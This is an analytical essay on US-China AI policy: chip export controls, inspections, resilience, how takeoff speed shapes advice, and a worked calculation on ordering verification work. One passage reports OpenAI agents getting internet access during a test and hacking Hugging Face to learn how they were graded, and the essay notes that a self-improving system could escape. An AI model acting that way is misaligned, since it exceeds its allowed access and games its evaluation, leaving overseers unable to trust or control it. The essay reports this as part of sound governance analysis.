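The United States can slow its own AI development and deny chips to China as parts of one policy. Rhodium Group explains the reasoning that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Export controls would slow China without its consent. But they don't let anyone inspect Chinese data centres, and a government that intends to keep its controls whatever happens can't offer to lift them in return for inspections.

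Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks go best when the United States has a large lead. Both claims could be partly true. A lead gives American negotiators more to bargain with, but a deal that froze that lead would give China little reason to sign.

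The proposal works better with short timelines. A threat involving chips would weaken as China's own industry grew. By the middle estimate, China could do without foreign chipmaking equipment in 2035. China could also retaliate, which is one reason Rhodium Group doubts that the United States will commit fully to strict controls. And a government that signed under pressure might stop admitting inspectors once the pressure eased, so this approach suits a hold of one or two years better than one of ten.

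### If the effects come gradually

Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. Their advice centres on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. They regard alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend, as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected. They also want to reform institutions, and are starting a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society.

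Resilience has an advantage over every policy that depends on chips, because it remains useful after inspectors lose track of the chips. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly is safer in 2045 even if a hidden project has built a model that helps design pathogens. But resilience takes time to build, and if institutions change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, many defences would not be ready for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028.

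Kapoor and Narayanan do not dismiss recent accidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. AI safety researchers have mostly treated such incidents as alignment failures. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

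Jensen Huang of Nvidia also sees self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development, but he called for developing AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. At a conference covered in *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a collection of reasonable engineering ideas, such as learning from experience and training on synthetic data. He said some people were using the term as a weapon to suggest a technology spiralling out of control. He thinks a company can let AI improve itself internally because it still has to test the result before releasing a product.

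Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents carried it out during a test. If a self-improving system causes harm inside the company developing it, or escapes, checks on the finished product happen too late to prevent this.

Huang's position also shows why a date alone is not very informative. When asked at the same conference whether artificial general intelligence had arrived, he said he thought it had, and he considers AI already superhuman in narrow areas such as driving. By that definition his timeline is shorter than Amodei's, but he doesn't expect a dangerous takeoff to follow.

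Some people outside the chip industry also agree with Huang's case against export controls. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller argues that AI is an information system with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon, and that its development is not a race. He agrees with Huang that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, and he suspects that American AI companies support controls to protect themselves from foreign competition.

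Mueller compares the controls with the US government's attempt to restrict cryptography in the 1990s, which it abandoned after businesses and civil society objected. The comparison is weak, because encryption methods are far easier to copy than chips. Mueller also notes that Beijing is already discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If so, lifting the controls might do little to keep China dependent on those chips.

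### Why similar timelines lead to different advice

The first three positions in the table concern a takeoff that could come within a few years. The last column shows the beliefs on which they differ.

| Position | Timing | Advice | Further belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster who expects a crisis | Before anyone finishes advanced verification tools | Prepare crude verification now | Frightened governments can reach a deal in weeks |
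| Anthropic's May paper | 2028 | Deny China chips | A lead can be secured in time and will grow |
| The author of the chip policy essay | Considers a takeoff before 2028 | Give up on production policy and cooperate | Factories take too long to build, and fights over hardware damage cooperation |
| Huang | General intelligence has arrived | Build faster | Ordinary testing is enough |

Rhodium Group thinks the fundamental question is whether full AI self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or unfold gradually. Two people who agree on when it will happen can reach opposite conclusions because they answer this question differently.

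Suppose two researchers both expect a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, with China eight months behind. The first expects a nine-month takeoff. A Chinese developer would then begin its own takeoff a month before the leader's ended, so lengthening the lag to 12 months would delay its start until after the period that matters most. For this researcher, quickly cutting off China's access to rented chips could be worth a serious diplomatic quarrel. The second expects a five-year takeoff. Even a 24-month lead would leave Chinese developers three years in which to join, so denying them chips could not replace an agreement, and a quarrel over chips might prevent the two countries from reaching one.

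China's likely behaviour matters just as much. If Beijing would never admit inspectors, preparing for inspections in China is wasted effort however soon AI arrives, and the main options left are denial and resilience. If it would admit them after a frightening incident, negotiators need to have procedures ready beforehand.

### Whether advice moved with the forecasts

The public record of a few prominent people doesn't clearly show their advice becoming less urgent when forecast timelines lengthened in 2025, or more urgent when they shortened in 2026. If advice depended mainly on timelines, some of it should have changed in this way.

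Anthropic called for strong export controls in 2025, when it estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027, and again in May 2026, when its estimate was 2028. The larger change came in September, when Amodei also called for pacing. He was responding to recent events rather than a new forecast, and he published two months before the AI Futures Project made its largest revision.

Huang's view of export controls hardly changed. In May 2025 he called them a failure (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). In 2026, with Nvidia's share of the Chinese market down to zero, he said the policy had largely backfired (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

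Huang moved away from caution on pacing within weeks. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August he said AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September, after other industry leaders had called for a slowdown, he put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold to the main argument of their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But by November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues also wanted more evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, so the events of 2026 affected what they thought was worth studying.

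The chip policy essayist changed position after learning how quickly different controls take effect, not because of a new forecast date. These examples are too few to describe governance researchers in general, and some of the people in them have a lot of money at stake. But they suggest that incidents and arguments about particular policies have changed more advice than revised median forecasts have.

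An adviser who recommends the same policy whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2035 may have found one that works in both cases, or may be ignoring the date. Asking which arrival date would change the recommendation helps distinguish the two. A recommendation for tighter chip controls should change if arrival is less than about two years away, unless the adviser expects a slow takeoff.

### Choosing steps under uncertainty

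Since nobody knows which forecast is right, planners can compare policies by how long they take to work. The table shows the chance that each policy takes effect in time if it starts at the beginning of 2027, based on the illustrative arrival dates from the worked calculation.

| Step | Time to take effect | Short view | Long view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records, inspection procedures, embedded evaluators | Under a year | 100% | 100% |
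| Tighter controls on chips | About two years | 60% | 95% |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | About five years | 25% | 85% |
| Mature verification and a full treaty | About five years | 25% | 85% |

The first row counts an arrival late in 2027 as in time. Inspections abroad would also need a deal. These steps are worthwhile under most timelines because they stay useful if AI arrives later. Even the most advanced devices can't monitor a chip that nobody has located, so sales records collected in 2027 would still matter in 2035.

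Equipment controls, secure chips and a permanent inspection agency help mainly under long timelines. Equipment controls are the riskiest of these for verification, because they might speed up Chinese self-sufficiency in the same years that they finally take effect. Some resilience work is quick, such as fixing a software flaw, which a company can do in days, but preparing a country's hospitals for a new kind of outbreak may take years.

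People who agree on all this can still disagree about where to put scarce staff and money. Some favour work for short timelines because it must be done soon, and they argue that other people can do the long-timeline work later, perhaps with far more funding once governments are alarmed. Others reply that rushed work may achieve nothing, whereas a five-year project could succeed if AI takes long enough to arrive, and that such a project can't be delayed if it needs all five years. This second argument is weaker for verification, because the tools may be finished after the period in which they would be useful.

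A rough calculation compares the two arguments. Suppose a small team can either start building monitoring devices immediately and have them ready at the start of 2032, or spend 2027 on inspection procedures first and have the devices ready at the start of 2033. If advanced AI arrives before the devices are ready, the procedures add two percentage points to the chance that a two-year hold succeeds. If it arrives after, the devices add five points instead of those two. Neither helps if the window closes before the hold ends.

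If the team starts with procedures, they cover arrivals in 2027, 2029 and 2032, and the devices cover 2038. On the short view, the gain in percentage points is:

2 × (0.40 + 0.28 + 0.12) + 5 × 0.03 = 1.75

Each number after a multiplication sign or inside the brackets is the chance that AI arrives on that date and the window stays open for two more years. If the team starts with devices, it gains nothing from arrivals in 2027 or 2029 but is ready for 2032:

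5 × (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.75

The same steps give the results for the long view.

| Order of work | Gain on the short view | Gain on the long view |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures first | 1.75 points | 1.56 points |
| Devices first | 0.75 points | 1.90 points |

Procedures do much better on the short view and only slightly worse on the long one. A team unsure which view to believe should start with procedures if it gives the short view more than about a 25% chance. Using a single 2032 date also overstates the harm of waiting a year, since some of those arrivals would actually come a little later.

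The answer depends much more on how useful the procedures are. If they add one point instead of two, the team should start with them only if it gives the short view more than about a 77% chance. A mock inspection of a real data centre would help the team estimate how useful they are, and could be finished long before forecasters agree on a date.

The field can work on inspection procedures and tamper-proof devices at the same time. The first five people who write procedures will probably achieve more than the next forty-five would by joining them, and some engineers who can build such devices would be little help in planning an inspection. With barely 50 people working on technical verification, it would be reasonable to assign a few to procedures immediately and let most of the engineers start on the devices.
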